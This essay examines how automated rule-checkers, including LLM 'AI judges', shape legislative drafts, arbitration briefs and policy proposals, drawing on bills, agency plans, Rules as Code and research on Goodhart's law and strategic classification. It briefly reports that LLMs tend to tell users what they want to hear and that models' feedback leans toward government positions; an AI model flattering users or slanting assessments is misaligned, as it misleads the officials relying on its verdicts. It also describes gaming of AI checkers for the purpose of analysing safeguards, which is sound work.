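# How automated rule-checking tools change what people propose: the risk, the evidence and the safeguards

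## What automated rule-checkers do and where they are used

An automated rule-checker is software that reads a draft rule, a legal case or a policy proposal and returns a verdict, a score or a list of faults. Simple checkers run fixed tests, such as a search for undefined terms or dead cross-references. Many newer ones rely on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a very large amount of human writing to produce and assess text. An LLM that grades, ranks or decides on texts is called an AI judge. Governments, arbitration companies and academics use such tools, or plan to, at stages from when someone first thinks of a rule to when an official applies it to a particular person.

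The proposer is whoever writes the text that the checker evaluates, such as a legislator, an agency, a company, a permit applicant or another AI system. The first-order risk is that the checker gives a wrong answer. The second-order risk is that proposers learn what the checker rewards and write for it, so later drafts may be worse than they would have been without the tool. An institution can learn little about the second-order risk from an accuracy test at launch, because a checker that is accurate then can still make later drafts worse.

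### Proxies, gaming and improvement

Automated rule-checkers measure features of a rule's text as a proxy for its quality, which they do not observe directly. It takes years of use in courts and workplaces to find out whether a rule is clear, lawful and worth its cost.

Suppose a tool lowers a draft's score for every undefined term. A drafter who has written "suitable equipment" can work out what equipment the rule should require and define the term accordingly. This improves the rule by making it clearer, and the score rises. The drafter can also game the tool by defining "suitable equipment" as equipment suitable for its purpose, which raises the score by the same amount but tells the reader nothing. Or the drafter may drop the equipment requirement because defining it was too much trouble. That might make the rule better or worse, and the score doesn't show which.

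The score rises in all these cases, so a rising average could reflect either better drafting or better gaming. Telling them apart requires an independent audit, in which someone draws a sample of drafts and reassesses it using a method that the proposers were not writing for.

A lot also depends on whether the output is advisory, meaning the proposer or the official may ignore it, or binding, meaning it determines whether the text proceeds. Real arrangements often fall in between, because an official may be free to overrule the tool but have little time or information to do so.

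People put checkers to three uses: screening rules, applying rules to cases, and ranking policy proposals.

### Screening rules

Governments were screening laws before LLMs existed. Danish officials, for example, check whether computers could administer a bill. Newer plans have software do more of the reading. In January 2026 Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, introduced the *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress, a bill for an annual AI review of every federal regulation in force. The White House budget office would run an AI system that flags regulations as "redundant" (another regulation does the same job, so removing this one would lose nothing essential) or "outdated" (newer laws, technology or rules have made it inapplicable or unenforceable). Staff at the responsible agency would then have 30 days to decide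 whether they agree, and their decision would be final.

The tool would only advise, and Moore's office said it would make no "automatic cuts", according to MeriTalk's *New Bill Would Deploy AI to Identify Outdated Federal Rules*. But a flag would carry more weight than ordinary advice, because an AI flag and a short staff review could replace notice-and-comment, the procedure in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's objections before finalising it. Once staff agreed with a flag, the agency would have another 30 days to remove the regulation, or to update it if it is outdated. By May 2026, the American Institute of Physics's tracker listed no step beyond the bill's introduction. A group of Republican senators introduced a companion bill in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review*. One of them, Jon Husted, pointed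 to his home state of Ohio, which has already used an AI tool to cut its state code.

The review would cover rules already in force, so it would affect drafting indirectly. An agency lawyer who expects the annual scan has a reason to word a new rule so that it does not look like an older one, which might remove real duplication or merely hide it.

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), runs a much larger review. Local legislatures, courts and other bodies file their rules with it, and officials check these against the constitution and national law. They received 2,309 documents in 2025, according to the annual report of the NPC Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, *关于２０２５年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025). After a citizen complained, they objected to a rule that admitted only cars with a purchase price of at least 120,000 yuan to the ride-hailing trade. The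 commission plans more "intelligent" (智能化) review in 2026 but does not say whether the software will, for example, search for documents or issue verdicts. In the commission's account of its 2025 work, officials make the decisions, then send an opinion to the body that made the rule and press it to amend or repeal the rule.

People who propose rules can use AI too. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that officials at the US Department of Transportation plan to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini, citing department records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that he wanted a complete version ready within 30 days for the White House office that reviews regulations.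 "We want good enough," he told colleagues. Under the plan, Gemini would only write drafts, and staff would correct them. But a proposer who can produce a draft in 20 minutes can also produce fifty and submit the one that does best on an automated check. Justin Ubert, a department official, predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

Some agencies may use the same tool to draft proposals and to check them. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the US Treasury has reported a tool that can both identify regulations for rescission and draft the regulatory documents. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, warns that LLMs tend to tell users what they want to hear, and that staff under pressure may, intentionally or not, cue a model towards the conclusion they prefer. A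 proposer who operates the checker can find it easier to change the question than to change the draft. Because an LLM may answer the same question differently on two occasions, Ascher recommends asking more than once and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. A proposer in a hurry could instead keep asking until the draft passes.

### Applying rules to cases

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision. Arbitrus.ai uses software as the arbitrator, which makes this a binding use. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, claim that it cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000 and performs as well as human arbitrators. They tested it on 100 hypothetical disputes and report no hallucinations (invented material), no incomplete responses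 and two ungrounded sources. Gandall is the chief executive of the company that owns the system, and McLaren is its chief technology officer. Because the disputes were hypothetical, no party stood to gain by working out how the system reaches its decisions, so the test bears only on the first-order risk.

The proposers here are the parties who write the briefs and, before them, the lawyers who wrote the contract. Kieffaber has imagined also letting anyone ask the machine beforehand whether an action would be legal and receive the same answer it would later give as a ruling. Arbitrus.ai does not offer this. The three authors consider it an open legal question whether giving one side an advance answer would count as partiality under the Federal Arbitration Act, the US statute on arbitration. Such a service would greatly help both people who want to obey the law and anyone who wants to keep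 rewording a clause until the machine approves the result they are after.

### Ranking policy proposals

The tools that rank proposals are mostly research projects, and their rankings are advisory. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,233 policy instruments on AI, with a human-annotated set for testing. Their main experiments test how well LLMs forecast whether a measure will pass, whom it affects, and whether it helps or harms them. An earlier version of the system did the ranking. For each of 15 goals, it took three candidate measures, scored each by multiplying hand-coded values for public salience, quality of implementation and risk reduction, and chose the one with the highest score. In 14 of the 15 sets, its choice matched the most popular pick of a panel of five LLMs acting as experts. Le and colleagues say they have not compared the system with human judgement.

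They also added random noise to the coded values to see whether the winner would change. The top choice held in 98.5% of trials with noise of up to 0.10 in either direction, and in 89.1% with noise of up to 0.20. This suggests that random coding mistakes are unlikely to change the winner, but it doesn't test the effect of an advocate for one of the measures, who would push the values in a single direction.

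Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, score whole packages of measures against harms such as political manipulation. In simplified form the score is

F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the reduction in harm, C the cost, D the support of lay people, and the Greek letters are weights that the analyst picks. To estimate M, an LLM takes short stories about the harm and rewrites them as if the measures were in force. A model aligned with lay people's ratings then scores both versions from 1 to 5 for the severity of the harm and for the number of people it reaches, and M is the average drop, with more weight on severity. The research team itself rated the costs. For political manipulation there were 31 possible measures, hence 2³¹ packages, just over two billion. No one can score them all, so the researchers used a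 genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps high-scoring packages and recombines them.

M is a proxy because it records how much milder a story reads. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this by describing M as perceived mitigation, and they write that such simulations should "support, never replace, decision-makers". The search also favours measures that the model happens to overrate, since these are more likely to survive each round. Some measures will therefore win because of scoring errors, even if no proposer has tried to exploit them.

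Public comments on US regulations are also small policy proposals, and at least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze them, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which collected 42.3 million comments from 2016 to 2026. Some comments supply wording for the final rule. *DOCKET* found that this was true of 10.8% of the comments it matched to a provision the agency later modified, and 26% of those it matched to a newly added provision.

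Spangher and colleagues also asked LLMs how a proposed rule should change, as an agency might before publishing it. Only 18% to 30% of the models' feedback matched anything in the human comments. Most models leaned towards the government's side, with an overlap of up to 68% with its claims and as little as 26% with those of labour unions. If agencies revised their drafts until such a model produced no more objections, I would expect the unions' concerns to drop out first, but this is an inference, because the researchers measured only what the models wrote.

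### The feedback loop

The second-order risk builds up in five steps.

1. An institution adopts a checker. Its makers have validated it on texts whose authors knew nothing about it.
2. The verdicts become known. Sometimes the institution publishes them: under the House bill, agencies would post a brief explanation of every decision on a flagged regulation. Elsewhere drafters compare notes.
3. Proposers infer what the checker rewards. They can compare the texts that passed with those that failed, or try out variations on a similar model.
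4. Drafts change, through improvement, gaming and the quiet removal of whatever tends to draw objections.
5. The checker now reads texts unlike those on which its makers validated it, so their accuracy figures describe a population of drafts that no longer exists.

A hypothetical example shows how much the last step can matter. Of 100 drafts, 50 define all their terms and pass the check, and 45 of those 50 are clear rules. A draft that passes therefore has a 90% chance of being clear. The next year, 40 of the drafters who failed add circular definitions, so 90 drafts pass, but still only 45 of them are clear. A draft that passes now has a 50% chance of being clear, even though the tool hasn't changed and still finds undefined terms without error.

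Wording alone can change a verdict even when nobody is trying to influence it. Le and colleagues had a second model paraphrase neutral descriptions of 48 real policy decisions without changing any facts, and their system changed its forecast for four of them. That effect is small, but experiments in which people and AI systems write for an AI judge can measure how much larger it gets when the writer wants a particular answer.

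Drafters can also fail to learn from past corrections. Between 2018 and 2024 the Chinese reviewers had to correct six documents from the same provincial high court, which had evidently not learned from the verdicts to draft within its powers. The NPC Standing Committee Legislative Affairs Commission hopes that past corrections will lead lawmaking bodies to catch problems at the drafting stage. Its reviewers are people, who can notice an evasive clause they have never seen before, so the Chinese experience applies only partly to software.

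### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s, though neither was writing about texts or software. One was Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. Officials had found a stable statistical relationship between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and hoped to use it to control the money supply. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". A regularity can collapse without anyone cheating. Banks and their customers responded to new conditions, and the old pattern had held only under the old ones. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist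 Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in 1976 that the more heavily people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He was writing about how to evaluate social programmes, and his examples included police crime statistics and school test scores. Goodhart's law predicts that a checker's score will come to mean less, but Campbell's law fits the second-order risk more closely because it adds that the drafting itself may get worse. Both laws describe tendencies without giving a rate, so an agency cannot use them to predict how quickly its checker will lose its value or whether the loss will be large enough to matter.

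People disagree about the effects of drafters adapting their proposals to automated checkers. Some see this adaptation as the purpose of a checker, since a drafter who learns to avoid the problems it flags has usually learned to write a better rule. Others expect proposers to game any score that decides outcomes, however carefully its designers chose what to measure. A third group thinks the larger harm is a narrowing of what rules can say, because drafters will give up provisions that a machine handles badly, including good ones. Still others think institutions can manage the effect through measures such as independent audits and limits on what the score can decide.

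## The case for letting writers adapt to the checker

People who welcome adaptation compare a checker to a spelling checker, because nobody minds if writers learn to spell to avoid the red underline. If a tool flags two contradictory clauses and the drafter fixes them just to pass the check, the contradiction is still gone. A drafter who has to define a vague term or state a missing cost also gives readers something they need. They argue that institutions should want drafters to learn what the checker looks for, because drafters will then make fewer such mistakes and human reviewers can spend their time on harder questions.

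These mistakes become more serious when they reach a court. Above the Law's *Trump Admin Plans To Let AI Write Transportation Regulations*, a commentary on the Gemini plan, argues that US agencies have more reason to remove ambiguity now that judges no longer defer to their readings of unclear statutes, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. AI could help experienced lawyers spell out contingencies that they used to leave open. But the commentary expresses doubt that the Department of Transportation wants this kind of help, given its general counsel's "good enough" standard. Whether AI improves the rules therefore depends a lot on what a draft has to do to pass.

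### Rules as Code

The most developed version of this argument, Rules as Code, is older than today's LLMs. It proposes that governments publish an official version of each rule that computers can run, alongside the ordinary legal text. *Cracking the Code* (Mohun and Roberts, 2020), an OECD working paper, describes how rulemaking usually works now. Policy officials decide what a rule should achieve, lawyers turn that into legal text, and other officials work out how to administer it. Then each business or agency that has to apply the rule writes its own software from its own reading of the text. The original intent can get lost at any of these steps, and questions about implementation often arise late.

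Writing the code while a rule is being drafted raises questions about its meaning earlier. A programmer has to know whether a person must meet both of two conditions or just one, and which clause takes precedence when two overlap. Human readers often settle such questions without noticing.

The term comes from New Zealand's Better Rules team. In January 2018 the government's Service Innovation Lab began a three-week project with people from several agencies and professions. According to the lab's *Legislation as Code*, the tax department, the business ministry, the office that drafts New Zealand's laws and a private software company took part. The lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* (2018) covers experiments with pseudocode (a plain-language sketch of a program), working software, and models of a law's concepts and decisions. Around the same time, the lab used coded legislation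 to build services that showed new parents and low-income homeowners what financial help they could get.

A later experiment in Singapore shows how coding can expose a fault. Morris (2021), in *Constraint Answer Set Programming as a Tool to Improve Legislative Drafting*, describes a method in which drafters write the legal text and the code together. The code must reflect only what the text says. The drafters record what they meant separately, as tests that state what result the rule should produce from given facts. A failed test means that the text does not do what the drafters intended. Morris (2020) had already compared this to test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the program.

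Morris tried the method on Rule 34 of Singapore's professional conduct rules for lawyers, which governs when a lawyer may take an executive post outside their own firm. He wrote in *“Rules as Code” Extended Abstract to appear in ICAIL ’21 Proceedings* that he had not expected to find a mistake, but coding the rule exposed an obscure drafting error. He then coded an amendment and showed that it solved the problem.

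*Rules as Code Demonstration in SWISH and s(CASP)* presents an amended version of Rule 34, which bans posts associated with any business on a list. Morris removed one item from the list and replaced it with a separate ban on any post that "materially interferes with" the lawyer's practice, availability or clients. The change suggests that the original rule applied the interference test to the business when it should have applied it to the post. A lawyer who attends a bakery's board meeting once a month and one who runs the bakery full time work for the same business, but only the second is likely to neglect clients.

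This is good evidence that formal checking can find faults that a rule's drafters missed. It is weaker evidence about how writers adapt, because Morris was imitating a drafting process and had nothing to gain from a pass. In his method the drafters also write the tests, and they would mislead only themselves by making them easy. That would change if another body required drafts to pass before accepting them, because a drafter in a hurry could then write tests that the draft was sure to pass.

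Mohun and Roberts (2020) were also cautious. They called Rules as Code "an early stage concept" and knew of no government that used it on a large scale. They left open what legal status the coded version should have, and how to find and correct errors in it. In comments on their paper, Barnes, de Koker and colleagues (2020) raised the problem of statutory interpretation and the need for an impact assessment.

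Healey and Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argue that AI can greatly reduce a company's cost of complying with cybersecurity regulations that duplicate or contradict one another. They still want better regulations, but they think harmonising them has "never been less important". This differs from claiming that AI will rewrite the regulations so that they agree. Their argument supports checkers only indirectly, because software that can map overlaps for a company could also show them to regulators. But it also weakens one reason to use a checker. If companies can comply cheaply with duplicate rules, there is less to gain from getting agencies to remove them.

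### When a score rewards real work

Making a flagged fault look fixed is sometimes easier than fixing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a scoring rule can still make real improvement the better choice.

In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several activities. The evaluator can't see the activities, only certain features of the result, such as exam marks. Each feature depends on effort as follows:

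F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j)

Here x_j is the effort the person spends on activity j, α_ji is how much each unit of that effort contributes to feature i, and f_i is an increasing function with constant or diminishing returns. The evaluator chooses a formula that turns the features into a score, and the person divides their effort to get the highest score they can. The main restriction is that better features must never lower the score.

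Kleinberg and Raghavan define κ (kappa) as the least time, in hours, in which some mix of activities would produce features at least as good as those from one hour of real work. It is never more than 1, because an hour of real work matches itself. If κ is below 1, the person has a shortcut. No permitted formula will then get them to do any of the real work, because they could always switch to the shortcut and have time left over. If κ equals 1, some formula makes it optimal to spend the whole budget on real work, and that formula can be a simple weighted sum of the features.

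Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. The same numbers can describe a drafter. Suppose a checker scores how fully a draft defines its terms and how fully it sets out its costs. Working out what equipment a factory needs raises both scores, because the drafter can then define the equipment and look up its price. Filler is faster to write, but each kind of filler raises only one score.

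| One hour spent on | Points for definitions | Points for costs | Total if both count equally | Total if only definitions count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the rule should require | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Writing empty definitions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Pasting in standard text about costs | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If only definitions count, the drafter will write empty ones. If both measures count equally, real work earns a higher score for the time spent, even though filler is the faster way to raise either measure alone. Matching an hour of real work would take 80 minutes of filler, with 40 spent on empty definitions and 40 on pasted text. Real work remains at least as good as filler as long as each measure has between one-third and two-thirds of the total weight.

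But if an LLM writes the filler and each kind earns 5 points an hour, matching an hour of real work takes only 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in all. κ then falls to 0.8, and no choice of weights will help. The break-even point is 4 points an hour. An LLM may also speed up the real work, and only the ratio of the two rates matters, but it is probably much better at writing plausible definitions than at finding out what equipment a factory needs.

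People who favour adaptation can therefore design the evaluator to score several things that the same real work improves. If filler takes too little effort, the evaluator has to measure something else. A more complicated formula of the same kind can't fix the problem, and neither can giving drafters more time, because κ doesn't depend on how much time they have.

The model assumes, pessimistically, that people care only about their score. Many drafters want their rules to work, and may do the real work even when a shortcut exists. The model also assumes, optimistically, that the evaluator knows how each activity affects each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) also studies people who only partly know the scoring rule, and describes computational obstacles to finding a good rule even when people know it fully. These are mathematical results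 about idealised people, and nobody has measured the equivalent of κ for a real checker and real drafters.

### Knowing which features cause quality

In the drafting example I stipulated which activity was the real work, but an agency has to find that out. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the example of a software company that screens job applicants partly by their open-source contributions (code written for public projects). Applicants notice and contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the company gets better applicants. But if skilled programmers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions improve applicants' records without improving their skills. A correlation between contributions and skill in the company's past data would fit either explanation.

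The paper defines the improvement that a scoring rule f produces as

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

where Y is true quality and E means the average. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules with a positive I(f) is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. Anyone with a dependable method for the first task could use it to do the second.

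An agency might find, for example, that regulations with more definitions face fewer lawsuits. Definitions may prevent lawsuits, or careful drafters may both write more definitions and make fewer other mistakes. Rewarding definitions reduces lawsuits only if the first explanation is at least partly true. The agency could test this by requiring extra definitions in a random half of its drafts, but it would have to wait years to compare the number of lawsuits.

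Rewarding a feature that doesn't itself improve a rule can still lead drafters to improve the rule. Suppose a checker counts references to comments from affected businesses. A reference alone doesn't make the rule better, but the easiest way to get comments worth citing may be to ask the businesses, and their answers may well improve the rule. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example of this kind, in which changing the real and the superficial feature together takes less effort than changing the superficial one alone. The effect would disappear if drafters could easily invent convincing comments.

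Much of the earlier research on strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to automated decisions, assumed that a person's true quality stays fixed when their features change. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption. A model that holds quality fixed can't show any improvement, so its pessimistic conclusions about adaptation come partly from the assumption.

The case for letting writers adapt to the checker is strongest when what it measures is part of what makes a rule good. For example, a reference to a repealed clause is itself a defect, because a reader who follows it finds nothing. With faults like this, there is little doubt that fixing what the checker flags improves the rule.

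### Human reviewers as targets

Drafters also adapt to human reviewers. An agency lawyer learns which phrases get through and which prompt a phone call from the reviewing office, and tells new colleagues. Removing the checker would not stop this. Defenders of checkers add that people are worse to adapt to, because two reviewers may disagree about the same clause and one reviewer may be stricter on some days than others. Only insiders know the reviewers' preferences, whereas a small town could run the same tool as a ministry.

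A checker is also fast enough that it can respond while the drafter still remembers why a clause is there. Occasional human correction doesn't always teach people much, as with the Chinese provincial court that reviewers had to keep correcting.

I find the point about consistency less convincing. Software can be inconsistent too, since paraphrasing alone changed some of the policy forecasts. Consistency also helps people gaming the checker as well as honest drafters, because wording that fools a widely used checker works on every draft, while wording that fools one human reviewer may fail with the next. A drafter can try fifty versions on a checker in private, but a human reviewer would soon get suspicious. Human reviewers can also ask what "suitable equipment" means, which makes an empty definition much less useful. Adaptation is normal, since drafters already write for people, but that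 doesn't show that adapting to software will be equally harmless.

### What a checker can read off the text

A checker can find a dead cross-reference or an undefined term from the text alone, and it can find many contradictions once someone has coded the clauses. It can also detect whether a draft includes a cost estimate, but the estimate's accuracy depends on prices and on what businesses do. An LLM might detect that a definition is circular, but people in the trade are better placed to judge whether a definition covers the right equipment.

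Rule 34 bans positions at businesses that detract from the dignity of the legal profession or are likely to attract legal business unfairly. Morris's program asks the user whether a business does either of these things, because the rule offers no guidance. It also asks whether other laws prohibit the business, but only because he had not coded those laws. Coding them could remove the need for that question, but the user would still have to judge what counts as dignified.

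Running a coded rule on data from outside its text can give some evidence of whether the rule will work. Morris suggested in 2020 that governments could use coded law to predict a policy's effects. For instance, a government could run a proposed rebate on household records and count who would qualify. The count would be reliable only if the records were accurate and people did not change their behaviour to qualify. Even a reliable count would not show whether the rebate went to the right people.

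The Chinese ride-hailing rule shows that a rule can be clear without being good. Its minimum car price is easy to code and leaves little room for interpretation, yet the national reviewers objected to it. A checker that looked only for unclear terms, dead references and contradictions would probably have found nothing to fix.

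## The case that a deciding score will be gamed

People who expect gaming can accept that the features a checker measures predicted quality in old drafts. They worry that this link will weaken once the score decides which drafts go ahead, because writers will then gain from a high score, as they did not before.

Suppose an agency receives 100 drafts, 60 sound and 40 flawed. Its checker passes 90% of the sound drafts and 20% of the flawed ones, so 54 sound and 8 flawed drafts pass. The next year, drafters know what gets a draft past the checker. They might make the flawed drafts look better without fixing the flaws, so that 70% of those drafts pass, or they might repair 20 of them.

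| | Sound drafts that pass | Flawed drafts that pass | Total passing | Share of passing drafts that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone adapts | 54 | 8 | 62 | 87% |
| After gaming | 54 | 28 | 82 | 66% |
| After repairs | 72 | 4 | 76 | 95% |

Like an average score, the pass rate rises whether people repair their drafts or game the check, and it could rise by the same amount. If gaming lifted the pass rate of flawed drafts to 55% instead of 70%, 76 drafts would pass, as many as after the repairs, but only 71% of them would be sound. An independent audit of 50 passing drafts would show the difference, with about 47 sound drafts after repairs and about 36 after gaming.

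In this example, gaming harms anyone who relies on a pass, such as a reviewer who skips drafts that passed. It doesn't cause any sound draft to fail.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can break the link between a proxy and the goal behind it. Only one of them, the adversarial kind, needs a proposer whose aims differ from the institution's.

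The **regressional** form arises because any score is partly quality and partly error, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as M = G + noise. An agency that picks the drafts with the highest M therefore selects for lucky errors as well as high quality. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a draft that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows the size of the error can discount the score. The discount has to be larger when the candidates are alike. If a proposer has an LLM write fifty versions of one rule and submits the top scorer, the versions are similar in quality, so most of the winner's lead is probably error.

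**Extremal.** Suppose the old drafts contain between 5 and 30 definitions, and those with more are clearer. A drafter who wants a high score then includes 200. No earlier draft had nearly so many, and a reader who has to keep looking up terms will probably understand less. The designers may have fitted a straight line to a curved relationship between definitions and clarity, or the relationship may change altogether past some point, and ordinary drafts give little warning of either.

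The damage from gaming a score depends on the checker's rare, very large errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which raising the score further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that a long tail favours harm. An agency therefore can't tell from its checker's average error which form it faces.

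In the **causal** form, the institution's own intervention breaks the link between score and quality, even though everyone may be acting in good faith. For example, good rules might tend to come with long explanatory notes because officials who have done the research have more to report. If the agency then requires ten pages of notes with every draft, officials will comply, and length will no longer show who did the research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models, in which selecting for high scores from a scoring model produces longer answers that are no better.

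In the **adversarial** case, a trade association wants an exemption that the agency would reject if it noticed. The association drafts the exemption in many ways, tries each draft on a similar checker and submits one that scores well. An exemption's value to the association may be unrelated to the checker's errors across all possible drafts, but the two are correlated among the drafts that pass, because the association submits only exemptions that the checker misses. Incentives can also create opponents. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they say may be legend, of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. Similarly, a government that rewarded agencies for every redundant provision they repealed might lead them to write redundant provisions.

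### Choosing the cheapest text that passes

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a two-player game between a Jury and a Contestant. Applied to drafts, the game works as follows.

1. The institution publishes a rule f that assigns each text +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. The proposer has a text x and can replace it with another text x′ at a cost c(x, x′).
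3. The proposer picks the x′ that makes f(x′) − c(x, x′) as large as possible.
4. The institution does well if its verdict matches the true quality of the original text x.

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to a proposer. A proposer whose text would fail therefore looks for the passing text they lose least by switching to, and switches if that loss is less than 2. A proposer whose text already passes leaves it alone. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school selected children on that basis, parents could buy many books that nobody reads.

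The institution sets the pass mark before proposers respond, so it can allow for padding. Suppose every draft has an honest score, which is its score before padding, and drafts with honest scores above 60 are good. Suppose also that padding takes enough effort that a proposer will add just under 20 points at most. If the pass mark is 60, every draft with an honest score above 40 gets in. If the pass mark is 80, only drafts with honest scores above 60 can reach it, so every decision is correct.

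Under this remedy, good drafts between 60 and 80 need padding to pass, and will fail if their drafters refuse to pad. The remedy also works only if padding takes everyone the same effort. If some proposers have software that halves that effort, they can add almost 40 points, and a pass mark of 80 admits any of their drafts above 40. Raising the pass mark to 100 would fix that but would shut out everyone else's drafts at 80 or below, so no single pass mark is right for both groups.

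Hardt and colleagues prove that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule for a broad family of cost functions, including those that depend only on the final text and not on where the proposer started. For general cost functions, they show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. The theory is therefore most useful when the costs of gaming are simple and the institution roughly knows them.

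The game also suggests which features are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and point out that a spammer who deletes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, the trade association can improve its definitions without losing anything, but deleting the exemption would defeat the purpose of its proposal. A checker that detects exemptions would be harder to game than one that counts definitions, unless the association can reword the exemption so that the checker misses it.

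Hardt and colleagues assume that the proposer knows the rule f. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) studied people who don't know the rule but get advice from an LLM. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recommend how each person should divide their effort. On average, the advice raised both scores and real qualifications about as much as the theory predicts for people who know the rule, and sometimes more.

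That weakens the hope that proposers won't tailor their proposals to an unpublished checker. Qualifications rose along with scores, which is mildly encouraging for those who welcome adaptation. But in two of the five settings, law school admission and personal income, people could change only features that truly affect the outcome, so the simulation left no room for gaming there. The models also recommended amounts of effort and wrote no texts, and nobody acted on the advice. Xie and colleagues' results don't show whether a bill that an LLM rewrote to score better would be a better bill.

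### Retraining the checker

An institution that notices gaming can retrain its checker on the new drafts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this settles down. They write θ for the settings of a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that arise once people face a model with those settings. Here D(θ) is the body of drafts that people write for that checker. Retraining means choosing

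θ_next = the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ_now)

and repeating. A stable point is a θ that is already the best choice for the drafts it brings about, so retraining returns the same checker.

Suppose a checker predicts a draft's quality from how fully it defines its terms, on a scale where one step is one standard deviation. In the old drafts, each step goes with 10 extra points of quality, so the designers give definitions a weight of 10. Drafters respond by padding their definitions, and each point of weight reduces the quality that goes with a step by half a point. The next year, a step goes with only 5 points. The agency retrains the checker and lowers the weight to 5, which makes padding less worthwhile, and a step then goes with 7.5 points. With further retraining, the weight rises to 7.5, falls to 6.25, and gradually approaches 6.67, where a step also goes with 6.67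 points of quality.

If each point of weight weakened the link by a full point, the weight would swing between 10 and 0 for ever. With a stronger reaction still, the swings would grow. Perdomo and colleagues prove the general version, which is that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data shift for a given change in the settings, γ is how sharply error curves upwards around the best settings, and β is how quickly the slope of the error changes as the data or the settings change. In plain terms, people must react mildly, and the best settings must stand out clearly from their neighbours. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. A pass mark makes a mild reaction less likely, because a small increase can send everyone who was just above it back to revise.

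Even when retraining settles, the result may not be good. The table compares three weights from the example, assuming that padding changes which drafts have full definitions but not how much drafts vary in definitions or quality.

| Weight on definitions | Link in the drafts that people then write | Squared error removed, compared with ignoring definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the original weight) | 5 | 0 |
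| 6.67 (the stable point) | 6.67 | 44 |
| 5 (the best weight) | 7.5 | 50 |

At the original weight, the checker predicts no better than one that ignores definitions. A weight of 5 predicts best, but an agency that started there would move up to 6.67 as it retrained, because retraining compares weights only on the drafts the agency already has, not on the drafts another weight would have produced. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable point is close to the best one when people react little. When people react more, stable solutions "can be far from optimal", as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) write in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, which develops ways to search for the best settings directly.

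"Best" in this theory also means only that the predictions are accurate. If every drafter stopped consulting the factories that a rule affects, and the checker correctly rated all the resulting drafts as poor, the checker would have zero error. An agency could therefore have a stable and accurate checker while its rules got worse.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of why retraining often settles. Hardt assumes that at least a small part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item. He extends the analysis to language models trained on model-generated text. Rules have such a part too, because whether a rule makes a factory safer doesn't depend on what the checker predicted. But the agency has to retrain the checker on evidence of that effect. If it retrains on the verdicts of reviewers who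 have come to defer to the checker, much of that independent signal is lost.

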